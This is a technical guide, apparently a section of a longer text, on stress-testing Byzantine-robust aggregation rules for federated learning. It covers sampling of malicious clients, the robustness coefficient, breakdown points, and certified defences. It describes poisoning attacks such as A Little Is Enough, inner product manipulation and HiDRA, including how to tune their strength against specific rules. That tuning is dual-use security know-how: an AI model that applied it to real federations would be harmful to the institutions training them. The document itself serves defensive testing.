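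Some attackers know more than their own data but less than every honest update. A hospital that takes part in every round receives the global model before and after each aggregation. If the server uses an equal-weight mean and a known learning rate, the hospital can work out the aggregate, multiply it by the number of clients, and subtract its own update to get the exact sum of the honest updates from the previous round. A phone that takes part only once can't do this. For a cross-silo federation, a test that limits the attacker to its own data is therefore too lenient, and it makes sense to test with full knowledge as well.

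### How many malicious clients reach one round

If a federation has P clients, A of them malicious, and the server draws n at random for a round, the chance of drawing exactly j malicious clients is

Pr(f = j) = (A choose j) · (P − A choose n − j) / (P choose n)

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 clients per round, a round includes one malicious client on average, and about a third of rounds include none. An operator might therefore set f, the assumed number of malicious clients per round, to 1, but more than a quarter of rounds would include at least two.

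| Assumed f | Share of rounds with a higher actual f | Expected number in 500 rounds | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 131 | almost certain |
| 2 | 6.0% | 30 | almost certain |
| 3 | 0.82% | 4 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.3 | 29% |

About four rounds in 500 include four or more malicious clients, which exceeds the assumed f of 3. If six honest clients send 1 and four malicious ones send −1,000, a trimmed mean with b = 3 drops three values at each end and averages −1,000, 1, 1 and 1, which gives about −249. The median still returns 1, because it fails only when at least half of the updates are malicious. One such round can destroy a model under the trimmed mean, but a test that fixes the number of malicious clients at three would never include one. Setting f to 4 makes such failures rarer, but Krum can't use that setting with only ten updates, because it needs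 n to be greater than 2f + 2.

Allouah and colleagues work out how many clients a server should sample to avoid such rounds. They want a probability of at least p that the actual f stays within the assumed f in all T rounds. Their proof shows that this holds if f/n lies between A/P and one half, and

n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(f/n, A/P)

D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

D measures how far apart two proportions are. A sample is safer if the rule tolerates a share of malicious clients well above the malicious share of the federation. Sampling every client also works, since the actual f is then at most A.

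For 150 clients with 15 malicious, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, Allouah and colleagues sample at least 26 clients and set f to 11. A run of 1,500 rounds needs 29 clients and an f of 13, because a longer run has more chances of an unlucky draw. These figures are cautious. Under the exact formula for drawing j malicious clients, f is 9 for a sample of 26, and even 15 clients with f = 7 would meet the 99% target. The larger sample is still useful because the rule has to tolerate 35% malicious updates (9 of 26) instead of 47% (7 of 15), and the error grows with that share.

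In a test on FEMNIST with 30 malicious clients out of 150, the researchers also found that training with nearest-neighbour mixing combined with the trimmed mean failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Larger samples help less and less, however. According to their theory, with 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, sampling about 200 already gives the best achievable order of error.

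Shejwalkar and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of sampled clients had no noticeable effect on attacks against robust rules. But they tested this with 1% malicious clients, and at that level a sample of 25 or 50 almost never contains enough of them to overwhelm a rule. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they show why a tester needs to know the share of clients that are malicious before choosing the sample size.

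### How large a share is realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on untargeted attacks greatly overstates the share of malicious clients. The earlier papers they reviewed used 50 to 100 clients, included all of them in every round and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code up to date with the app. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

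For large cross-device federations, the paper therefore proposes at most 0.1% malicious clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. An insider at the company that makes the app might be able to control more than 10% of clients, but could probably control the server too, and then the aggregation rule would offer no protection.

The cost argument depends on each client being a separate real device. If an attacker can register thousands of fake clients from a single computer, the price per client falls sharply. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake clients, and say that an operator who can't should fix this before using federated learning. A tester can check whether the operator blocks fake clients by trying to register some.

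The researchers then measured the damage at these low shares of malicious clients. They used FEMNIST with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and a set of shopping records called Purchase with 5,000, and sampled 25 or 50 clients per round. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They also ran a model poisoning attack with 0.1% malicious clients for 5,000 rounds. It did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it lowered accuracy with norm clipping by less than five points.

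Two details of the tests favour the aggregation rules. First, as the paper defines them, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean take the actual number of malicious clients as a parameter, a number no real server knows. Second, all the attacks were untargeted, although the paper notes that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

The most surprising claim, that even the plain mean is highly robust at realistic shares, has weaker evidence behind it. In the introduction, accuracy on FEMNIST falls from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning and to 73.4% under model poisoning. The results section starts from 82.3% and gives losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, so the two sections differ even on which attack is worse. The CIFAR-10 result at a 0.01% share is hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

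How the paper scores damage matters even more. It uses the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. But the model poisoner in this test multiplies its update by a huge number, and Shejwalkar and colleagues say that once the server selects a single such client, the model permanently stops learning. With 0.01% malicious clients on FEMNIST, three or four of the 34,000 clients are malicious. The server selects 50 clients per round, so the chance of selecting at least one malicious client within 500 rounds is about 90%. In most runs the final model would be ruined, but its score would be the best accuracy it reached before that happened. The result is still useful to an operator who checks the model on clean data after every round and can restore an earlier version, but it does not show that the mean withstands the attack.

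Still, preparing for an unrealistic attacker can make the model less accurate. The same paper compared rules on CIFAR-10 with no attack and 1,000 clients whose data differed. The mean, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. An operator who chose Krum because it did well in a test with 30% malicious clients would lose almost half the model's accuracy to guard against an attack that may not happen.

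### Random participation in TFLlib

Chen and colleagues make a similar case about backdoors and built a test framework, TFLlib, to support it. TFLlib simulates 100 clients and samples 10 at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients are malicious, and they get no special access to later rounds. The tests cover two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for the others. In the "practical" condition, clients differ in their data, computing power and connections. The "ideal" condition removes these differences, except that FEMNIST keeps its natural split by writer.

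Under ideal conditions, several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets, judged by their average success over the last tenth of training. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase remained effective at every share of malicious clients, while three others did much worse. EdgeCase uses unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have.
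- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack called DBA, which splits the trigger among several clients, reached a high success rate at one share. Ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed.
- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still succeeded often.

Increasing the number of malicious clients did not always make the backdoor stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors are a real threat but less reliable than they appeared in earlier tests.

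These results don't directly test robust aggregation rules, because TFLlib's experiments use only FedAvg. The framework includes untargeted attacks, but the paper omits their results. The set-up also defines the two conditions by how much the clients differ, so the comparison is more informative about heterogeneity than about random participation. One of the weak attacks, model replacement, normally relies on scaling up the malicious update. The paper's threat model forbids scaling, and the paper doesn't specify the scaling factors it used, so the attack may have failed because the update wasn't scaled up.

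To support their case, Chen and colleagues also calculate that 71 of 100 clients would have to be malicious for a sample of 10 to contain at least four of them with 99% probability. That figure treats the ten draws as independent; without replacement, 69 are enough. The calculation applies only if the attacker needs at least four malicious clients in almost every round, which may not be the case. With only 10 malicious clients, a sample would include four or more about once in 120 rounds, which could be enough to break a trimmed mean.

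They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, which is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. With 10 malicious clients, the chance that the server selects at least one of them in each of five given consecutive rounds is 13%, and such a streak is almost certain over a whole run.

### Small federations and the worst case

The range in TFLlib is 10 to 1,000 times higher than the limits Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, although both papers call their assumptions practical. The table compares them with other settings.

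| Setting | Clients | Sampled per round | Malicious share | Malicious clients per round, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack papers, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | 50–100 | all | 20–50% | 10–50 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning on FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 1–10% | 0.1–1 |
| Allouah and colleagues, FEMNIST | 150 | 26 | 10% | 2.6 |
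| Four hospitals, one malicious | 4 | 4 | 25% | 1 |

The last row shows why testers of small federations can't adopt a limit of 0.1%. In a federation of four hospitals, the smallest possible attack involves one hospital, which is 25% of the clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in cross-silo federations because the members sign contracts and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to break into an institution and stay there unnoticed, or the institution itself would have to risk legal action. The researchers therefore tested only data poisoning in this setting. The attacks had a negligible effect, even under the plain mean, whether the compromised patients or customers were spread across 50 institutions or concentrated in a few.

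That is good evidence about a few bad records in a large federation, but it doesn't cover a whole institution that sends bad updates. This can happen by accident. If a hospital's new software swaps two diagnosis codes or sends updates with the wrong sign, the server receives the same numbers as it would from an attacker. A contract may settle who pays for the damage but doesn't prevent it.

Worst-case testing is sensible here because its assumptions are close to the real situation. The attacker takes part in every round, can infer much about the honest updates and makes up a large share of the federation. Worst-case testing also narrows the choice of rules before training starts. With n = 4 and f = 1, Krum does not meet its condition and Bulyan has no values left to average, but the median and trimmed mean can both run. If two of the four hospitals could collude, or use the same faulty software,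 half of the updates may be bad and no aggregation rule can guarantee a useful result.

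## Testing the rule alone, before any training

An aggregation rule is a function that takes n vectors and returns one, so a tester can examine it without any clients, data or model. The quickest check is to calculate whether the rule's guarantee holds for the planned n and f.

### Enough clients

Krum's original guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, and a trimmed mean must drop at least f values at each end, as *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) states. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, as Malkani notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026). The table applies these conditions to small federations. Both medians need only n > 2f.

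| n | f | Both medians | Trimmed mean, b = f | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | valid | same as the median | too few clients | too few clients |
| 4 | 2 | too few clients | no values left | too few clients | too few clients |
| 6 | 1 | valid | averages 4 values | valid | too few clients |
| 6 | 2 | valid | same as the median | too few clients | too few clients |
| 10 | 1 | valid | averages 8 values | valid | valid |
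| 10 | 2 | valid | averages 6 values | valid | too few clients |
| 20 | 1 | valid | averages 18 values | valid | valid |
| 20 | 2 | valid | averages 16 values | valid | valid |

The trimmed mean equals the coordinate-wise median whenever trimming leaves one or two values, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. With four clients and f = 1, trimming leaves two values, so a test that compares the two rules will find no difference between them.

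Krum can fail completely if there are too few clients. With five clients and f = 2, it scores each update by the distance to its nearest neighbour. Two malicious clients that send the same vector therefore both get a perfect score of zero, and Krum returns that vector, whatever it is. With six clients, each score includes two neighbours, so at least one of a malicious client's neighbours is honest. A malicious update then can't score well if it is far from every honest update. The original proof doesn't cover six clients, though.

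Allouah and colleagues prove that a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original is robust for every n above 2f, including n = 4 with f = 1. Failing the check in the table therefore means only that the original version has no guarantee.

Software may not warn about any of this. With six clients and f = 1, Bulyan still has two values per parameter to average, so a program can return a plausible vector even though the guarantee doesn't apply.

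### Weights can matter more than numbers

These conditions are stated in numbers of clients, but a weighted rule weights clients by their number of examples. A weighted median sorts the n values of a parameter, adds up the clients' weights starting from the lowest value, and returns the value at which the total reaches one half. If one client holds more than half the weight, the total always crosses one half when that client's weight is added, so the rule returns that client's value for every parameter, which is its entire update. For example, if a client with 53% of the weight sends −50 and five others send 1, the weighted median is −50.

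The weighted geometric median has the same flaw. Suppose the heaviest client has a share w of the total weight. Moving the output a distance δ away from that client's update adds wδ to the weighted sum of distances, which the median minimizes. The move brings the output closer to each other update by at most δ, so it subtracts at most (1 − w)δ. If w is above one half, any move increases the sum, so the output stays on the heaviest client's update.

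This can happen with honest data, since one centre in a federation that Malkani studied holds 53.4% of the training images.

A tester can check a weighted median by adding up the largest weights until they reach one half. If five clients have weights of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the two largest hold 70%. The rule can withstand any one malicious client but not those two, even though n > 2f holds for n = 5 and f = 2.

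### The robustness coefficient

If a rule passes these checks, the next thing to know is how large its error can be. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues introduced a measure that works for any rule. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − m‖² ≤ κ · V

where m is the average of the vectors in S and V is their variance, meaning their average squared distance from m.

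S is the set of honest clients. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because the rule's input doesn't identify the honest clients. Multiplying every update by ten multiplies both sides by 100, so κ does not depend on the scale of the updates. If the honest clients all send the same update, V is zero and the rule must return that update.

Any number larger than a valid κ also satisfies the definition, so published values for the same rule can differ. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the coefficient as the smallest valid number, which equals the largest ratio of squared error to variance that any input can produce. κ has this meaning from here on.

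κ also limits the damage in training. Allouah and colleagues consider clients that send full gradients whose variance never exceeds G². With a suitable learning rate, after T rounds the squared length of the remaining gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. More rounds remove the second term, but only a better rule or more similar clients can reduce the 4κG².

### A limit for every rule

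No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* needs only zeros and ones.

Let n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, they agree exactly, so the rule must return 0. But the clients that sent 1 could be honest, with f of the zeros coming from malicious clients. The rule receives the same numbers and still returns 0. The honest group now contains f ones and n − 2f zeros, so

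- its average is f/(n − f), and the squared error is f²/(n − f)²;
- its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

The limit on the squared error divided by the variance is f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. For ten clients, the limit is 0.125 with one malicious client, 0.75 with three and 2 with four.

The same argument shows why no aggregation rule can work from the updates alone once f reaches n/2. If half of the clients send 0 and half send 1, either half could be the honest one, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1. The server can break the tie only with outside information, such as a trusted dataset or the knowledge that one particular client is honest.

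Operators who don't know f may set it high to be safe, but overestimating it worsens the limit. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) repeats the proof for a server that tolerates an assumed number a of malicious clients when only f exist. The limit becomes a/(n − f − a). With ten clients, one of them malicious, the limit is again 0.125 for a = 1, but rises to 0.5 for a = 3 and 0.8 for a = 4. Even with no malicious clients, a = 3 gives 0.43, because a rule designed to ignore three clients will sometimes ignore honest ones.

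### What a single input can show

In the earlier example of ten clients, the nine honest updates average 1.0 and have a variance of 0.0133. When the malicious client sends −50, the mean of all ten updates is −4.1, so its squared error is 26.01, about 1,951 times the variance. The trimmed mean is off by only 0.025, so its squared error is about 0.047 times the variance.

That ratio is below 0.125, the supposed minimum κ for any rule. This is consistent because 0.047 comes from one input, while κ is the largest ratio over all inputs, including every possible set of honest updates. Any single input gives only a lower bound on κ.

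Two other inputs with the same n and f show that a single test can mislead. In the "lone outlier" case, eight honest clients send 0, the ninth sends 1, and the malicious client sends 0. In the "split" case, five honest clients send 1, four send −1, and the malicious client sends 1.

| Rule | Malicious client sends −50 | Lone outlier | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,951 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
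| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.047 | 0.125 | 0.020 |

The median has no error on the first input but by far the largest error on the last, where it returns 1 although the honest average is 0.11. The mean does best on both new inputs, so someone who tested only those would choose the one rule with no finite κ. In both new cases, the malicious client sends exactly what many honest clients send, and most of the error arises because the rule ignores an honest minority.

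### Known values for the main rules

Nobody can test every input, so researchers prove upper bounds on κ. The table lists the bounds from Allouah and colleagues, where r = f/(n − 2f), and their values for 20 clients. The mixing columns use their result that nearest-neighbour mixing turns a coefficient κ into at most (κ + 1) · 8f/(n − f).

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | f = 1 | f = 1, with mixing | f = 2 | f = 2, with mixing |
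|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.33 | 3.09 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
| Both medians | 4(1 + r)² | 4.46 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.39 |
| Limit for any rule | r | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The trimmed mean's bound shrinks towards zero as the malicious share does, but Krum's stays near 6 and the medians' stay near 4. Better proofs can't close this gap entirely, because κ for these three rules is at least 1/3 whenever f is at least 1, as Allouah and colleagues show by generalising the split example. With 1,000 clients, one of them malicious, and honest values split almost evenly between −1 and 1, the ratio is still 0.998.

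In a small federation, the constant in the mixing result matters because the factor 8f/(n − f) is below one only if fewer than one in nine clients are malicious. When 5% of clients are malicious, mixing roughly halves the bounds for Krum and the medians, but at 10% it makes them slightly worse. Mixing worsens the trimmed mean's bound in both cases.

These are only bounds, and mixing did much better in the researchers' experiments. They trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data, and recorded the best accuracy each rule reached under each of five attacks. Mixing raised the lowest of the five results from 10% to 70% for Krum, from 19% to 75% for the coordinate-wise median, from 58% to 75% for the geometric median and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the trimmed mean's gain, which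 doesn't follow from their worst-case bound. A table of upper bounds is therefore a poor way to rank rules, though it is useful for catching mistakes in code.

Bareilles and colleagues have since narrowed the range of κ for two rules. With 20 clients and f = 1, they bound κ between 0.90 and 6.15 for Krum and between 0.22 and 1.92 for Multi-Krum averaging n − f updates. With f = 2, the ranges are 1.00 to 6.56 for Krum and 0.50 to 2.62 for Multi-Krum. These results are consistent with practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum, but the ranges overlap, so they don't prove that its κ is smaller.

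### Heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point

The breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which a rule can no longer guarantee a bounded error. It is at most one half, by the zeros-and-ones argument. During training it can be much lower, because honest clients may differ more when the model is far from a good solution.

A small case of least-squares regression shows this. The model has one parameter θ. One client's data give the gradient θ and another's give the gradient 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit as θ grows. A fixed bound G² on the variance is therefore false even for this simple task. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a more flexible assumption,

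V ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

where g is the average honest gradient. In the two-client case, G² = 0 and B² = 1.

Under this assumption a rule's squared error can be as large as κG² + κB²‖g‖². If κB² reaches 1, the error can be as long as the gradient itself, and it may cancel the server's step completely. Their proof that training converges therefore requires κB² < 1. Substituting the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), gives

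f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point is 50% if B² is 0, 33% if it is 1, 25% if it is 2 and 10% if it is 8. Real rules have a larger κ, so their guarantees end at lower percentages. A median with the bound of 5.06 from the table above has a guarantee only if B² is below about 0.2.

No training method can have a breakdown point above 1/(2 + B²) for every federation that fits the assumption. The proof uses a federation in which f clients have losses that are lowest at one point and f others have losses that are lowest at a distant point. The remaining clients have nearly flat losses, so their gradients give little information about where the model should be. The server can't tell which of the two groups is malicious, and once the fraction of malicious clients reaches the breakdown point, the two points can be arbitrarily far apart.

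Allouah and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice by training a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians in turn. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. Giving each honest client a single digit is an extreme case, but sign reversal is a crude attack, and a better one might have succeeded with fewer malicious clients.

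A tester can estimate B² for a real federation by recording honest gradients at several stages of an attack-free run and comparing their variance with the squared length of their average. The estimate will be rough, since Allouah and colleagues found tight values of G and B hard to obtain and used a heuristic.

### Large models

The bounds on κ for the median and the trimmed mean do not depend on d, the number of parameters, but *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) calls these rules weak because their error can grow with √d. Both results are correct because they compare the error with different quantities.

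Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of d parameters with standard deviation s, and an attacker shifts the trimmed mean by 0.2s in every parameter. The total error has length 0.2s√d. κ is based on comparing this with the total spread of the honest updates, s√d, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.2 in a model of any size. Choudhary and colleagues compare the error with the spread along the direction in which honest updates vary most, which is s here, so their ratio is 0.2√d.

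The more useful comparison depends on the length of the honest average. If s is 0.001 and the honest average has length 1, the error is 0.2 in a model with a million parameters and 2 in a model with 100 million. The attacker could therefore reverse the server's step in the larger model, even though κ is the same for both.

Rules with stronger guarantees examine whole directions instead of single parameters. If a malicious update is one standard deviation off in each of a million parameters, no single parameter looks unusual. But along the direction that combines all the shifts, the update lies 1,000 standard deviations out. Filtering rules exploit this in three steps:

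1. Find the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. Remove the updates that lie far out along it, or reduce their weight.
3. Repeat until the largest variance falls below a threshold, then average what remains.

The error bound of such a rule has no factor of √d. However, finding the direction exactly takes time proportional to d³, which is too slow for modern models, so practical versions split each update into chunks and filter each chunk separately.

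Choudhary and colleagues built HiDRA, an attack that exploits this shortcut by giving every chunk an error close to the largest the filter allows. A million parameters in chunks of 1,000 make 1,000 chunks, and their combined error is about 32 times as long as one chunk's error, which brings back the factor of √d. In several tests with 20% of the vectors corrupted, HiDRA reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5%. The theorem about the rule was still true, but the software ran a different one. A test on short vectors, which need no chunks, would have missed the problem.

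In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) claim to have removed the need for chunks. Their rule, RandEigen, uses a fast randomised method to find the direction of greatest variance. It also replaces the fixed threshold with a check on whether the filtering has converged, so the server doesn't need to know how much clean updates vary. The running time is roughly proportional to n·d, the size of the input, and the error bound has no factor of √d. RandEigen ran about 15 times faster than the previous kind of filter with 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. It reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack and stopped all ten attacks in the tests, including HiDRA.

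The guarantee holds only on average over the rule's random choices. It also assumes that fewer than one in twelve vectors are malicious, so a federation needs at least 13 clients to be covered against one attacker. Lee and colleagues found in experiments that the rule still worked with 20% malicious vectors, but the guarantee doesn't cover that many. They also caution that an attack might succeed without moving the average much in any round. Kolluri and Saxena worked on both HiDRA and RandEigen, so a test by another group would make the claim more convincing.

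### A one-shot test

A one-shot test runs the rule once on each of many sets of vectors and records the worst error.

1. Write down the version of the rule, its settings, n, the assumed f and the actual f. Check the conditions on client numbers and weights.
2. Collect sets of honest vectors. Draw some from a known distribution, and record others from early, middle and late rounds of an attack-free training run. Use the real number of parameters and any chunking that the server uses.
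3. Add the known hard cases, such as the lone outlier and the split.
4. For each honest set, search for the f malicious vectors that move the output furthest from the honest average. A simple search picks a direction, such as the opposite of the honest average, and tries many lengths along it.
5. Divide the squared error by the honest variance. Report the largest ratio, the input that produced it, and the rule's proven upper bound.
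6. Report whether the output still points roughly the same way as the honest average.

González and colleagues give a small example that is a good first check of the code. Three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and a malicious client sends the negative of their average. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) instead of the honest average, (4, 5, 6). The squared error is 6.75 and the variance is 18, so the ratio is 0.375, below the upper bound of 4.5 for four clients and f = 1.

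The search in step 4 matters because the most harmful update is often inconspicuous. Bareilles and colleagues use an input like the following to prove their lower bound for Multi-Krum. Of 20 clients, 16 honest ones send 0, two honest ones send −1, and two malicious ones both send a value z. Multi-Krum averages the 18 updates with the lowest scores.

| z | Ratio of squared error to variance |
|---|---|
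| 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 |

When z is below 1, the malicious clients are closer to the majority than the two honest outliers are, so Multi-Krum keeps the malicious updates and drops the outliers. When z is above 1, it drops the malicious updates and returns exactly the honest average. A tester who tried only large values of z would report that the rule works perfectly. González and colleagues' software automates the search by trying a range of attack strengths and keeping the one that moves the output furthest.

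A ratio above the proven upper bound means the code has a bug or implements a different version of the rule. A ratio below f/(n − 2f) on recorded updates is not suspicious, since that limit describes the worst possible honest updates and the operator's own may be easier. The report should separate the hard cases, which test whether the rule works as its theory predicts, from the recorded updates, which give an idea of the damage in this particular federation. Rules that involve chance, such as bucketing, need many repetitions on each input, and the report should give the worst result as well as the average.

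The absolute error also belongs in the report. When honest clients differ a lot, the variance is large, so the ratio can be small even if the error vector is longer than the honest average.

### Certificates

A one-shot test can find a harmful input but can't prove that no worse one exists. Certified defences such as FLCert and CRFL come with a proof, but it covers the model's predictions, not the aggregate.

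FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group, and labels each input by a vote among the models. Suppose 100 clients form 20 separate groups, and 14 of the 20 models label a road sign "stop" while six label it "yield". One malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it changes at most one vote. Three malicious clients could reduce the result to 11 against 9, and "stop" would still win, but a fourth could force a tie. The label is certified against three malicious clients, whatever updates they send, even if each group uses the plain mean.

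The certificate covers one input at a time. On another input the vote might be 11 to 9, and a single malicious client could then force a tie. The certificate also guarantees only that the label won't change, and the label may already be wrong. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly and certifies against a given number of malicious clients. This method usually lowers ordinary accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the clients. The guarantee also relies on the attacker being unable to register fake clients in many groups.

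CRFL trains a single global model and protects it against backdoors. The server clips the model's parameters and adds random noise to them during training. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among them. The result comes with a certificate that the winning label would have been the same without the attack, provided the attack stays within certain limits, such as how many clients take part in it and how far their poisoned examples differ from clean ones. A malicious client that sends an arbitrary vector can exceed those limits, so an operator who expects model poisoning can't rely on the certificate alone.

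## Choosing the attacks

Few aggregation rules come with a certificate, so a tester usually has to judge a rule by the attacks it withstands, and the result depends on which attacks the tester tries. A rule that discards distant updates will stop an attacker who sends huge numbers, but it may accept updates from an attacker who keeps them close to those of honest clients. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared a range of attacks and defences and concluded that every defence had its own weakness.

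### Crude attacks as a check on the set-up

In the simplest attacks, malicious clients send random noise, reverse the sign of their own updates (sign flipping) or train normally on wrong labels (label flipping). None of these attacks requires knowledge of the other clients. If honest clients have similar data, a robust rule should withstand all three, and a failure probably means that the code has a bug or that f has the wrong value.

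Crude attacks are useful only if they are strong enough to seriously disrupt training with the plain mean. In the earlier length-limit example, two reversed updates out of ten left the mean at 60% of its honest length, which would slow training but might hardly change the final accuracy. If the malicious clients also multiply their updates by ten, the mean becomes −1.2 times the honest average, and the model moves in the wrong direction. A tester should therefore run the plain mean under the same attack as a control. If training with the mean still works, the attack can't distinguish a robust rule from no defence.

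### Staying within the honest spread

Honest updates differ from one another, so a rule can't reject every update that deviates from the average. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this. The malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across the updates, and all send μ + zσ, with z small enough that no single value looks unusual. But they shift every parameter at once, in every round. With 20% malicious clients, the attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%.

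The strength z comes from a head count. To control the median, the malicious clients need enough honest clients on their side to make up a majority:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

The malicious clients then choose z so that about s honest clients probably lie further out than they do. In the paper's formula, z is the largest value for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With n = 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 2, (n − s)/n is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

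With 12 malicious clients out of 50, s is 14, the fraction is 36/50 and z is about 0.58. But the 14 clients have to come from the 38 honest ones, so dividing by 38 would be more accurate. That gives a fraction of 24/38 and a z of about 0.34. Since two testers can use the same attack at such different strengths, a report should state z as well as the attack's name.

The formula fails in small federations. With four clients, one of them malicious, s is 2, the fraction is one half and z is 0, so the malicious client sends the honest average. Any even number of clients with one attacker gives the same z. (Dividing by the number of honest clients gives a negative z for four or six clients, which is no better.) In the earlier example of nine honest clients whose updates average 1.0, the tenth would send 1.0, and the mean, the median and the trimmed mean would all return 1.0. The plain mean would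 get a perfect score because the test contained no attack.

Baruch and colleagues let the malicious clients estimate σ from the spread of one another's updates. A lone attacker that can use only its own data has just one update, so it cannot estimate σ this way. In a four-hospital test, the tester therefore has to compute σ from the honest updates and choose z by trial.

### Reversing the direction

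Robustness bounds limit how far a rule's output can move but not in which direction. If the output points away from the true gradient, the model gets worse even when the distance is small. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits this gap with inner product manipulation, an attack in which every malicious client sends −ε times the honest average, where ε is the attack strength.

They illustrate the weakness of the median with five numbers. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. This can happen whenever the average of the honest values is small compared with their spread. Late in training it is small, because gradients shrink but their noise remains. With 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, the proof covers any gradient whose average is below 0.29 standard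 deviations in every parameter.

Xie and colleagues found that large values of ε defeat the median and small ones defeat Krum. They tested the median with 12 malicious clients out of 25 and Krum with 11 out of 25, close to the most either rule can tolerate. Their results show that the weakness exists, but give little idea of how much damage a few attackers could do.

### Why each rule needs its own strength

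No single attack strength suits every rule, as a calculation for Krum shows. Suppose 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, train a large model, and let V be the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. If the honest updates deviate independently, the squared distance between any two of them is about 2V. The squared distance between a malicious update and each honest one is about D² + V, where D is the malicious update's distance from the honest mean.

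Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 36 nearest neighbours, which gives about 72V for a typical honest update. A malicious update has 11 identical copies at distance zero, so only 25 of its neighbours are honest and its score is 25(D² + V). Krum therefore selects a malicious update if D² is below about 1.88V. For A Little Is Enough, this allows z up to about 1.37, more than twice the strength from the formula.

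The table shows how far the attack moves each rule's output on average for one parameter, in standard deviations of the honest values. The figures are approximate and assume a normal distribution.

| Strength z | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, b = 12 | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

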